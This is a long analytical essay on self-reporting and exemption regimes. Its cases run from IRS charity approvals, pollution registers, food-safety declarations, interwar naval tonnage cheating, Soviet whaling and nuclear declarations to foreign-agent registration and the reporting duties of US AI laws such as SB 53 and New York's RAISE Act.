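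For *More Information Is Needed to Make Informed Decisions on Streamlined Applications* (2022), TIGTA, the inspector general that audits the IRS for the US Treasury, invented five organisations and applied for exemption for each. The IRS approved the four that claimed a qualifying purpose and put them on the public list that donors rely on. It flagged the fifth, to which TIGTA had given an ineligible mission. The staff had followed their procedures, which allowed them to catch an applicant that described a disqualifying activity but not one that falsely claimed a qualifying purpose.

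The five test cases show that fraud was easy, but not how common it was. TIGTA also describes a man Brooklyn prosecutors indicted in May 2022 for allegedly setting up 23 fraudulent charities and collecting at least $152,000. The IRS had approved 56 short-form applications from him in two years, all with the same address.

### The IRS's defence

The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Study of Taxpayers That Obtained Recognition as IRC § 501(c)(3) Organizations* includes the IRS's reply to the 2015 study. The IRS argued that attestations about founding documents carried little risk, because examiners had rarely been able to link a defective document to improper activity and because it had turned down fewer than 1% of applicants even when all of them sent full paperwork. The short form also saved time. Over its first two years, the IRS processed it in 14 days on average, compared with 97 for the long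 form, and moved 31 staff from reading applications to examining operating organisations.

The low denial rate is weaker evidence than it seems. The Taxpayer Advocate Service replied that before 2014 the IRS made applicants correct defective documents before it approved them, so these defects didn't lead to denials. Later figures in TIGTA's audit fit this account. Examiners found document problems in 6% of the organisations that had used the long form, compared with 16% of those that had used the short form.

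That 16% is still well below the Taxpayer Advocate Service's figures, and an internal IRS study of organisations approved in late 2014 found a similar rate of 18%. The gap may exist because some organisations had amended their documents before an examiner arrived, or because the samples covered different states. The IRS is less likely to have read the law more leniently, because when it looked at some of the organisations in the 2015 sample, it found inadequate clauses in up to half of them.

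The IRS mainly argued that a document does not show how an organisation will behave. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Exempt Organizations* gives the counterexample of a group whose stated purpose was to run a farmers' market. This description was probably accurate, and it made the group ineligible under the IRS's own guidance, but nobody at the IRS had read it. Dissolution clauses can also matter. About a third of the 15,000 organisations approved on the short form in 2014 later lost their exemption automatically because they had filed nothing for three years. If such a group closes without a proper clause, its founders may be able to keep what donors gave.

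There is little evidence on how the organisations actually behave. Examiners revoked the exemption of 4% of the short-form organisations they examined and 2% of the long-form ones, which suggests that most were doing roughly what they had promised. But the IRS generally does not revoke an exemption over a defective document. From 2018 to 2021 it completed 1,328 of these follow-up examinations, or 0.6% of the applications it approved. After TIGTA's audit, the IRS agreed to study whether it could require founding documents, but it refused to ask for a fuller account of activities.

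### Income that others can see

The IRS also compares what people report with what its auditors find, and groups income by how much people other than the taxpayer report about it. The net misreporting rate is the share of income that should have been declared but wasn't. For wages, which employers report to the IRS and withhold tax from, the rate was 1% in 2014 to 2016, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap*. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* gives a rate of about 55% for income that others report little or not at all, including some business, farm and rental income.

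The Danish audit experiment found the same pattern in a different tax system, so the American gap is unlikely to come from a quirk of US law. As in Denmark, some of the American misreporting may be honest error. Withholding also collects most of an employee's tax before the employee reports anything.

The IRS estimates these rates from past returns and projects them forward, so its figures for 2022, the latest that the Tax Policy Center discusses, do not show whether people have become more or less honest since those returns were filed. New estimates are overdue. According to GAO's *Tax Gap*, the IRS also lacks the data to fully represent non-compliance in some parts of the tax system.

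### Declared releases and measured air

Air monitors can provide a rough check on factories' pollution reports, which no employer or bank can confirm. Since the late 1980s, US plants that handle more than set amounts of certain chemicals have had to declare their yearly releases to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. The law lets plants estimate these quantities and does not require them to install monitors. Declared releases fell steeply in the following years, and officials often cited this as a success.

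De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the declared reductions with chemical concentrations at the EPA's air monitors. When plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always show similar ones. This does not prove that any particular plant misreported, because a monitor also picks up traffic and other sources outside the register, and the wind may carry a plant's emissions away from it.

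De Marchi and Hamilton checked declared chemical releases against Benford's law, which holds that in many sets of naturally varying quantities, about 30% of figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Invented figures often depart from this pattern. The declared releases of lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not follow it. That is a reason for suspicion, although rounding and shared estimation formulas can also distort first digits without any intent to deceive.

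### Promises without sanctions

Researchers used the same register to test whether companies kept a voluntary promise. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US chemical industry's trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care, which committed its members to improve their environmental and safety practices. The code had no explicit sanctions for members that broke it.

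King and Lenox (2000) found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members of an industry code improved their environmental performance more slowly than comparable non-members, so membership was a poor guide to conduct. A company could benefit from the code's reputation without doing the work, and companies with poor environmental reputations had the most to gain. The plants reported their own performance figures, so the comparison would be misleading if members reported their releases more fully than other firms did. The code may also have raised standards across the whole industry, which a comparison between members and non-members would miss.

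Some firms keep their promises to police themselves. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including plants that had committed to finding and disclosing their own violations. These plants were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

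A likely explanation for the different effects of threats and surveillance is that a plant under threat commits itself to placate the regulator, while one that volunteers already intends to improve. Surveillance then gives both a reason to follow through. The result on past violators is the most awkward for an exemption regime, because promises of good conduct are least reliable from the firms that most need to change.

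### Food ingredients that makers declare safe

All these comparisons start from a list of parties that filed something, but one exemption in American food law may leave no such list. Since 1958, a company has needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use a new food additive, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe for its intended use. The maker may decide for itself that its ingredient meets this standard and start selling it without telling the FDA. Since the late 1990s, the agency has invited companies to send in their reasoning but has not required them to.

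In a 2013 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Neltner and colleagues examined the 451 notices that companies sent between 1997 and 2012. Every safety judgment came from an employee of the maker, an employee of a consulting firm, or a panel that the maker or the firm had chosen. This arrangement resembles the old audit market in Gujarat, where the plant picked and paid its auditor, but it does not show that any of the judgments were wrong.

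Those 451 are the companies that volunteered, so they presumably had the stronger cases. In earlier work, Neltner and colleagues estimated that makers had reached about 1,000 such decisions without notifying the FDA. That figure is necessarily rough, and nobody can calculate an error rate without seeing the decisions. New York City's law on hiring algorithms has a similar gap, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

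Sometimes regulators produce the missing record only after people report harm. In 2022 hundreds of Americans reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish that contained tara flour, made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA had not assessed the flour before it went on sale. In 2024 the agency concluded that it did not meet the standard for being generally recognized as safe.

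In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending the practice of companies declaring ingredients safe without notifying the agency. Later that year the FDA added a proposed rule to its agenda that would make the notices mandatory. Companies may go on deciding in private until a final rule takes effect. Under such a rule, the FDA would still rely on makers to send the notices, but it could compare the ingredients printed on food packages with the notices it had received. This would work less well for flavourings, which a label may group under a single general name.

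## Warship tonnage, whale catches, nuclear declarations and lobbying registers

Governments also report on themselves to other governments, often about activities in shipyards, at sea or in laboratories that outsiders can't easily inspect. Some of these reports were false for years, and usually only an accident, a war or the fall of a government exposed them.

### Warship tonnage

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were heading into a naval arms race that none of them wanted to pay for. In 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each and cruisers, which are smaller and faster, to 10,000. The 1930 London Naval Treaty also limited the total cruiser tonnage of the three largest navies. Germany accepted limits in agreements with Britain in 1935 and 1937.

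A ship's tonnage in these treaties is its weight, which changes with what it has on board. American warships had to cross the Pacific, so they needed far more fuel than Italian ones in the Mediterranean, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018). A limit that counted fuel would have left the Americans less weight for guns and armour. The negotiators settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. No ship sailed in that condition, so a foreign officer would have had to guess how much of a passing ship's weight was fuel.

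A navy that under-reported its ships' tonnage could build stronger ships than the treaty limits allowed, or more of them. Japan's Mogami-class cruisers are an example. Under the 1930 treaty, Japan could build another 50,955 tons of cruisers with smaller guns by the end of 1936, according to Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers*. The naval staff planned four ships of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450, for a total of 50,900. But it also wanted each of the first four to have 15 guns, heavy armour and a speed of 37 knots. Even with a welded hull to save weight, the design had reached 9,500 tons by 1931. Six ships of that size would have weighed 57,000 tons, so Japan would have had to give up at least one cruiser if it had reported their tonnage honestly.

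Nobody was responsible for checking compliance with the naval treaties. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) found no sign that the negotiators had considered an inspection body. Navies relied on good faith and on their attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad, who seldom complained that they lacked information.

Several navies reported false weights or exceeded the limits without admitting it:

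| Ship or class | Reported or permitted tons | Actual standard tons | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mogami class (Japan), as redesigned in 1936 | 8,500 | 11,200 | 32% |
| Gorizia, of the Zara class (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,712 | 17% |
| Scharnhorst (Germany) | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
| Bismarck class (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |

The German figures come from a navy memo of February 1938, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938). The memo also gives false figures for draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline. A heavier ship sits deeper, and draught was harder to see than length or width, which anyone could estimate from a good photograph. For a planned battleship of 56,200 tons, the memo lists three possible tonnages to report (46,850, 45,000 and 43,000), each with a shallower draught to match.

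One department in the German navy advised against reporting more than Britain, Russia or Japan was likely to publish, in case others blamed Germany for an arms race. Germany also had reason to keep the figure low because the treaties had "escalator clauses", which let a country exceed the limits if another power did so first. That same month, *Strong Cruisers*, a newspaper report in Papers Past, described British, French and American notes demanding that Japan disclose its building plans. Britain threatened to build larger ships if Japan refused. A truthful German report could have given Britain similar grounds to do so.

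Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, did not dispute the violation at his trial in 1946, according to the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*. He said that the extra weight had gone into internal walls to make the ships harder to sink, that his designers lacked experience with heavy warships, and that Germany had stayed within its total tonnage until the war. All of this may be true, but inexperience explains only why the ships were overweight. The navy knew their real weight when it chose what to tell the British. The 1937 agreement even allowed larger ships in some circumstances, if Germany gave notice.

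The United States instead reclassified some of its ships' weight. It was converting two unfinished battlecruisers into aircraft carriers but could not make them work within the treaty's limit of 33,000 tons each. Another clause let navies add 3,000 tons to existing ships for protection against aircraft and submarines. The Americans decided this allowance also applied to the carriers, and listed the 36,000-ton ships at 33,000 tons with an asterisk for most of the ships' careers, according to Naval Gazing.

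Japan's Chidori class was a real adjustment because Japan designed the ships themselves to fall outside the limits. The 1930 treaty exempted warships of up to 600 tons, so Japanese designers drew up a vessel of about that size and called it a torpedo boat to distinguish it from a destroyer. They gave it half the weapons of a large destroyer, which made up more than a fifth of its weight. On trials the first ship was top-heavy and about 90 tons overweight, so the designers added bulges to the hulls of the others to steady them. In March 1934 one of the class, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm during a night exercise when it was a few weeks old, and only 13 of the 113 men aboard survived.

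The navy then reviewed the stability of its recent ships and removed guns and torpedo tubes from the Chidori class. Britain, France and Italy also built small warships to fit the exemption, apparently without a similar disaster. A limit on weight alone encourages designers to put as much as they can into each ton, which in this case endangered the crew.

The Mogami cruisers' lightened hulls bent in moderate seas, and a typhoon badly damaged two of the ships. Strengthening the hulls and adding bulges raised each ship's weight to 11,200 tons, so even five of them would have exceeded the quota.

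Foreign navies learned some of this before the war. In August 1936 an explosion damaged the Gorizia, which went into dry dock at Gibraltar, a British base. British officials examined the ship and concluded that it was over the limit, but they made no formal complaint and Italy faced no consequences. By October 1942, when the United States was at war with Japan, the US Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942) listed the cruisers at 8,500 tons "official" and 14,000 "estimated". The German memo became public when prosecutors read from it at Nuremberg in November 1945, according to a transcript on the history website PHDN.

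The treaties still achieved a good deal. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, navies scrapped ships exactly as the 1922 treaty directed, and governments cut their naval budgets. Faking the scrapping of a battleship is much harder than understating its weight. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) puts the battleships and battlecruisers given up at 771,000 tons for the United States, 591,000 for Britain and 415,000 for Japan, though competition then moved to cruisers and submarines.

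Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) argues that the limits restrained even navies that cheated. A cruiser declared at 10,000 tons could be perhaps 12,000, but a 20,000-ton ship with much larger guns would have been obvious. By the post's rough estimate, a navy could hide about 30% before the lie became conspicuous, which is close to the Mogami figure. So a weakly enforced limit may still work as a looser limit, but only for countries willing to lie.

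### Soviet whale catches

Whalers killed their catch in remote seas and cut it up on board, so inspectors could not weigh the whales later. The International Whaling Commission, which 15 countries agreed to create in 1946, set catch limits and banned the hunting of some species. Member governments reported what their fleets caught. In the Antarctic, the fleets at first shared one quota, and the season closed for everyone when the reported total reached it. A country that reported less than it caught could therefore kill more whales without ending the season sooner.

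Soviet whaling fleets had targets under the state's economic plans, and crews earned bonuses for exceeding them. Misreporting its catch let a fleet meet its target without causing a dispute abroad. The International Whaling Commission required inspectors on factory ships, the large vessels that processed the whales, but each country appointed its own, much as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors. The commission could not fine anyone and left punishment to the government whose fleet had broken the rules.

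In *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham use Soviet records to estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales in the twentieth century and left about 179,000 of them, about a third, out of their reports. The underreporting was worst for humpbacks in the Southern Hemisphere. The Soviet Union reported about 2,700 and killed more than 48,000, roughly half of them in two seasons from 1959 to 1961. It overreported fin whales, which its fleets could legally hunt, and this helped disguise the catch of other species.

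Whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand ran out of humpbacks in the early 1960s, and the reported catches did not explain the shortage. This suggested that something was wrong, but it did not show who had killed the whales. In 1993 Alexei Yablokov, an environmental adviser to the Russian president, revealed the Soviet falsification at a scientific conference. Soviet biologists had kept copies of the real figures, sometimes at home and at some personal risk. Researchers used these copies and official archives to correct the record.

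The real figures had survived because Soviet planners needed them to run the industry and pay bonuses, so the fleets kept one set of books for the planners and another for foreigners. The German navy also needed to know how much its battleships weighed. An organisation that lies about a figure it uses itself will often have records that prove the lie, though outsiders may have to wait a long time to read them.

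Norway proposed independent observers in the 1950s, but members argued over the details for years, and the commission's scheme began only in 1972. Unreported Soviet catches then fell steeply. The observers probably deserve much of the credit, since a carcass is hard to hide from someone on deck, but by then there were also far fewer whales left to catch. Many observers also came from another whaling country. Japan and the Soviet Union exchanged them in the North Pacific, so each had a reason not to embarrass the other.

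### Nuclear declarations

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. They declare their nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none of the material has gone missing. Countries with a clean record can buy reactors and fuel more easily and avoid sanctions.

Until the 1990s, routine inspections covered only the sites a country had declared. The agency had the legal right to request a "special inspection" elsewhere but did not use it to look for secret facilities. Its inspectors could check whether the fuel in a declared reactor matched the country's records, but they had little chance of finding an undeclared plant.

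Iraq took advantage of this. Inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was enriching uranium, which can make it usable in bombs, at undeclared plants, and did some of its secret work in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Its declared figures could be correct because they left out the illegal programme.

The programme came to light because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors far wider powers. In June 1991, acting on intelligence, a team photographed trucks leaving a military base with large magnets for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to much of the programme within weeks. It disclosed more in 1995, after the official who had overseen its weapons work defected.

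IAEA inspectors found evidence against North Korea's plutonium declaration by testing dust from the plant. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel, in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant and sent the dust to laboratories. Plutonium-241 decays into americium at about 5% a year. Separating plutonium removes the americium, so the amount in a sample shows how long ago the separation happened. After two years, about 9% of the plutonium-241 has decayed, and after three years about 14%. The dust contained plutonium separated at several different times, which did not fit the single operation North Korea had declared.

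In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two sites it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and in March it announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended that decision after talks with the United States, left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The sampling proved that the declaration was false, but it did not show how much plutonium North Korea had and gave the agency no way to make the country open the sites.

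A "small quantities protocol", introduced in the 1970s, exempts countries that say they have very little nuclear material from most of the inspection rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A country can qualify if, for example, it has less than ten tonnes of natural uranium and no material in a nuclear facility. The IAEA treats ten tonnes of natural uranium as potentially enough for one bomb, after enrichment. Most of the countries concerned have no nuclear industry, and the exemption spares them and the agency unnecessary paperwork. But under the original version, a country did not even have to send an initial inventory, and the agency generally could not inspect to confirm that it qualified, so the exemption depended on the country's own word about how much material it had.

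The agency tightened the protocol in 2005. Countries that accept the new version must send an inventory and allow inspections, and a country that plans to build a nuclear facility no longer qualifies for the protocol. The agency could not impose the change on countries that already had the old version, so it has had to persuade them one by one. Saudi Arabia, which was building its first research reactor, kept the old terms until 2024.

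The main response to Iraq and North Korea was the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that adopts it declares much more, including uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples. The agency also compares declarations with satellite images, trade records and published science, so a false declaration has to match many other records to go unnoticed. More than 140 countries have the protocol in force, but it is voluntary, and a country planning a secret programme has a reason to decline it. Advocates of AI treaties often cite this system as a model for verifying compute.

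### Foreign agents and lobbyists

Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA), anyone who does political or public relations work in the United States for a foreign government, political party or company may have to register with the Justice Department. Registrants must disclose their contracts, payments and activities in detail, and label the material they distribute.

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act has several exemptions, including ones for ordinary commerce, legal representation, and religious or academic work. People decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They can ask the Justice Department for an opinion, but they don't have to tell it that they have claimed an exemption. The department's only list of foreign agents is the one they create by registering.

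Since 1995, agents for foreign companies or private groups have been able to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead of FARA, which requires much more detail. They cannot use this exemption if the work mainly benefits a foreign government or political party. Two Washington firms used it from 2012, when they lobbied for a Brussels-based non-profit that promoted Ukraine's relations with Europe. The non-profit had stated in writing that no government or party controlled it. In 2017, while its links to Ukraine's former ruling party were under investigation, both firms registered under FARA for the work they had done years before.

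The Justice Department's inspector general audited enforcement of the older law in 2016 and found that the department had brought only seven criminal cases under it between 1966 and 2015. In the files the auditors examined, 62% of first registrations were late. The unit in charge could not compel people to hand over documents in a civil investigation, and it looked for unregistered agents largely by reading the news and other public sources. Because nobody knows how many agents it missed, the auditors could not measure the rate of non-filing.

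A criminal investigation into another matter changed behaviour. In 2017 the special counsel examining Russian interference in the 2016 election charged Paul Manafort, a former chairman of Donald Trump's campaign, with offences that included failing to register. Manafort had already registered, late, and disclosed more than $17 million in payments from a Ukrainian party. Registrations rose noticeably over the next two years. The wording of the exemptions had not changed, so many of the new registrants had probably begun to read them more cautiously.

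The threat has since weakened. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the law only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, and the registration unit to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. The civil remedy is a court order to register, with no fine, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the department could not obtain one after the agent had stopped working for the foreign client. Under Bondi's policy, an agent who stays off the register, finishes the job and does nothing like spying therefore risks very little. A later attorney general could reverse the policy and prosecute some of the same conduct, which may be enough to keep cautious law firms registering.

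Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they spend working for that client over three months. A consultant who spends 10 hours of a 40-hour contract on lobbying is above the threshold, at 25%. If the client also buys 15 hours of strategic advice, the share falls to 10 hours in 55, or 18%, and the consultant need not register as a lobbyist despite doing the same lobbying. Because consultants record their own hours, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a preparatory phone call counted as lobbying or as advice.

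GAO checks a random sample of lobbying reports each year and generally finds that most filers can document most of what they reported. Because the sample includes only filed reports, GAO will not find the consultant who spends 18% of their time lobbying, or one who spends 60% and never registered.

### Reports that earn protection

Pilots have a reason to report honestly because the report can protect them. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

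The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. The FAA will not fine pilots or suspend their licences for a violation if they reported the incident within ten days, the violation was not deliberate, and they have had no other violation in the past five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, controllers and others have sent in about two million reports.

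This fits Kaplow and Shavell's account of why people confess. The FAA has removed almost all of the penalty for confessing an honest mistake. But pilots have most reason to file when they think a controller has noticed the mistake, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often mistakes happen.

Regulators cannot simply copy the scheme for exemptions, because a firm that truthfully reports 52 employees takes on new duties, while a pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude does not. Waiving the fine for a late or corrected headcount might still persuade firms that had misread the rule to come forward.

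Human-rights treaties are a less obvious counterexample. Governments that join them send periodic reports on their own conduct to committees of independent experts, who can criticise but not punish. Many reports arrive years late, and governments describe their own record favourably.

Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons argue otherwise in *The Proof Is in the Process* (2020). They cite research that associates reporting with later improvements in rights, and gather evidence on how it could help. Officials who prepare a report have to collect information that their government may never have had. Committee members then question them in public. Domestic campaigners submit their own reports, use the committee's criticism to press legislators, and return at the next review to ask what has changed. Courts sometimes cite the committees' conclusions.

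It is hard to be sure that the reporting caused the improvements, since governments that take part conscientiously may already have been inclined to improve. Creamer and Simmons also describe better conduct, which does not show that the reports became more accurate. A self-serving report can still be useful if it gives campaigners a claim to contradict, but this requires that people who know the facts are free to speak and that the government cannot get lighter treatment by describing itself favorably.

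### Do treaties need enforcement?

Political scientists have long argued over whether such treaties need penalties. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes held that countries generally intend to keep the treaties they sign, and that breaches mostly come from vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change an economy or a bureaucracy. They considered sanctions expensive, hard to organise and usually irrelevant, and preferred to clarify the rules, publish what each country does, help those that struggle and press the rest to explain themselves. This became known as the managerial view.

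George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was high and enforcement rare, but thought this might be because most treaties require little that countries would not have done anyway. If a treaty requires a country to give up something valuable, the country is more tempted to cheat, and the threatened punishment has to be larger to deter it. A shallow treaty has a small B in the condition B > pF + c, so compliance with it is almost no evidence of how countries would behave under a demanding one.

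*Disarmament in Perspective* anticipated part of the managerial view in 1968. It found no meaningful link between supervision and compliance in the arms agreements made between the world wars. Countries largely kept the treaties they had negotiated freely, including the naval ones, and broke those that victors had imposed, such as the Treaty of Versailles, even though Versailles had inspectors.

One weakness of that finding is that inspectors find violations. The naval treaties had no inspectors, so they would have appeared better observed than Versailles even if countries had cheated equally on both. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency counted the 1935 agreement between Britain and Germany among the treaties that the signatories appeared to have honoured. Yet a German navy memo shows that the navy gave the British false figures, and Raeder had admitted this in court. The study does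 show that a lack of inspection can hurt honest countries too. American officers were convinced that Japan was secretly fortifying its Pacific islands. Japanese records did not support this, but the suspicion made the officers less willing to trust any Japanese promise.

Otherwise, the naval record fits the argument of Downs and colleagues fairly well. All three leading powers wanted to save money in 1922, and they scrapped their ships. Problems arose with cruisers and new battleships, where the limits kept navies from building what they thought they needed. Chayes and Chayes would expect explanations like Raeder's excuses about inexperienced designers, but inexperience does not explain the invented draughts. Japan left the system openly in 1936 once it wanted a much larger fleet.

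The whaling case partly supports both sides. The Soviet government understood the rules and was able to count whales, and decades of meetings did not shame it into honesty. But the improvement after 1972 came from observers, without new fines, and that kind of openness is central to the managerial programme. The size of the penalty matters less when an observer makes a lie impossible to sustain, just as it mattered less for Danish employees whose salaries the tax authority already knew.

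Detecting misreporting was not enough in North Korea, where inspectors had laboratory evidence of it but the government refused them entry. The British officers who examined the Gorizia also knew of the misreporting, and their government chose to do nothing. The managerial view seems strongest where a party has made a mistake or would be embarrassed by exposure. It is weak where a party wants what is forbidden badly enough to accept the embarrassment, and exemptions from expensive duties are likely to attract some such parties.

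These cases are not a representative sample. Historians write about Iraq and the Soviet whalers because their reports were spectacularly false, while few people have studied the many countries whose nuclear declarations inspectors have checked every year without incident. A reader who knew only the famous cases would greatly overestimate how often self-reports fail. There is also a bias in the other direction, because false reports that were never exposed don't become case histories. The Soviet catch figures looked ordinary until 1993, and they might still look ordinary if the biologists had thrown away their copies.

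## AI reporting rules in operation

Most AI reporting laws let developers make the initial decision about whether they have anything to report, as the American law on foreign agents does for lobbyists. Some require developers to tell a regulator what they decided. Others require nothing from developers that consider themselves exempt, so officials can't distinguish a small model from a large one that its developer hasn't reported.

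### A federal duty that lasted fifteen months

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 created the first American duty to report large training runs. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to describe how they protected the model from theft and how it performed in safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law under which wilfully withholding required information is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

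Each company judged for itself whether a run would pass the threshold, but the order also required reports from anyone with a large enough cluster of computers. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024) gives the order's definition of such a cluster as machines in a single data centre, joined by fast network connections, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% of full speed. Officials could therefore have questioned a company that reported a cluster but no large training run.

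In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly. Each would have covered the past quarter and any training planned for the next six months. Chaudhry welcomed the proposal in a piece for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, but wanted chip makers and data centres to report as well. Officials could then compare their figures with the developers'. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalised the proposal, and Congress has not passed a replacement.

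### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, kept the federal threshold. The text is in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or has begun a training run intended to exceed that number. A developer is "large" if its gross revenue, including that of companies it controls or that control it, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

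Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model, and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any critical safety incident within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments in the release reports. It must also send the office a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

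None of these documents has to state the model's training compute. A release report covers matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A developer that wants to avoid the law can therefore publish nothing, on the view that its model used less than 10^26 operations, without having to falsify a compute figure.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that SB 53 has no register to identify the developers it covers and no independent way to verify what they report. The paper describes a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee developers but can compel it only through oversight. The problem is worst for models that a company never releases, because outsiders can test a public model and guess at its size but cannot examine an internal one. SB 53 covers internal use through the periodic summaries, but a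 developer will send those only if it has already accepted that the law applies to it.

California officials may manage without a register of developers while there are few to watch. In October 2025, few companies had publicly disclosed training a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025). It cites a projection of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. By then, some would probably come from companies that officials had not thought to ask.

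The law's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a release report and report incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under the law if it does neither. A laboratory funded by investors, with little revenue, could stay in that position for years. Because a developer's size is judged by the previous year's revenue, a company that grew from $400 million to $2 billion in 2027 would become a large developer only in 2028.

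For large developers, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. The law doesn't say how to count violations. If each missing document counts as one violation, a developer that released two models in a year and ignored the law would face at most $7 million for seven missing documents (one framework, two release reports and four quarterly summaries).

False statements carry the same maximum penalty, but the ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, and whether it follows its own framework. A false public claim that a model used 9×10^25 operations does not obviously fall under any of these. The ban also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. That exemption does not apply to missing documents, so a developer that honestly miscounted its compute could still owe a penalty for not publishing them.

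Employees might expose a developer that wrongly considered itself exempt. SB 53's special protections for staff who report violations cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who knows how long the chips ran may have no such role, but California's general whistleblower law still protects them.

The duties are probably light for the companies that can most easily afford them. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and one of them, Anthropic, supported the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. If those companies comply, that will be weak evidence of how they would treat a more burdensome duty, such as having to delay a release.

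Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. A California Legislature analysis lists late amendments that dropped independent audits due to start in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust who is covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a developer is covered.

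### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act will create a register of large frontier AI developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). These developers will have to file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must identify the company and, if it is privately or closely held, its owners, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

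According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, developers must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the cost of the office that runs the scheme. The fee gives a developer a small reason to stay off the register, but it also gives registered competitors a reason to point out developers who are missing from it. For example, if five developers split a $10 million bill equally, each would pay $2 million, and adding a sixth would reduce each share to about $1.67 million. The state may divide the bill differently, and such sums hardly matter to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

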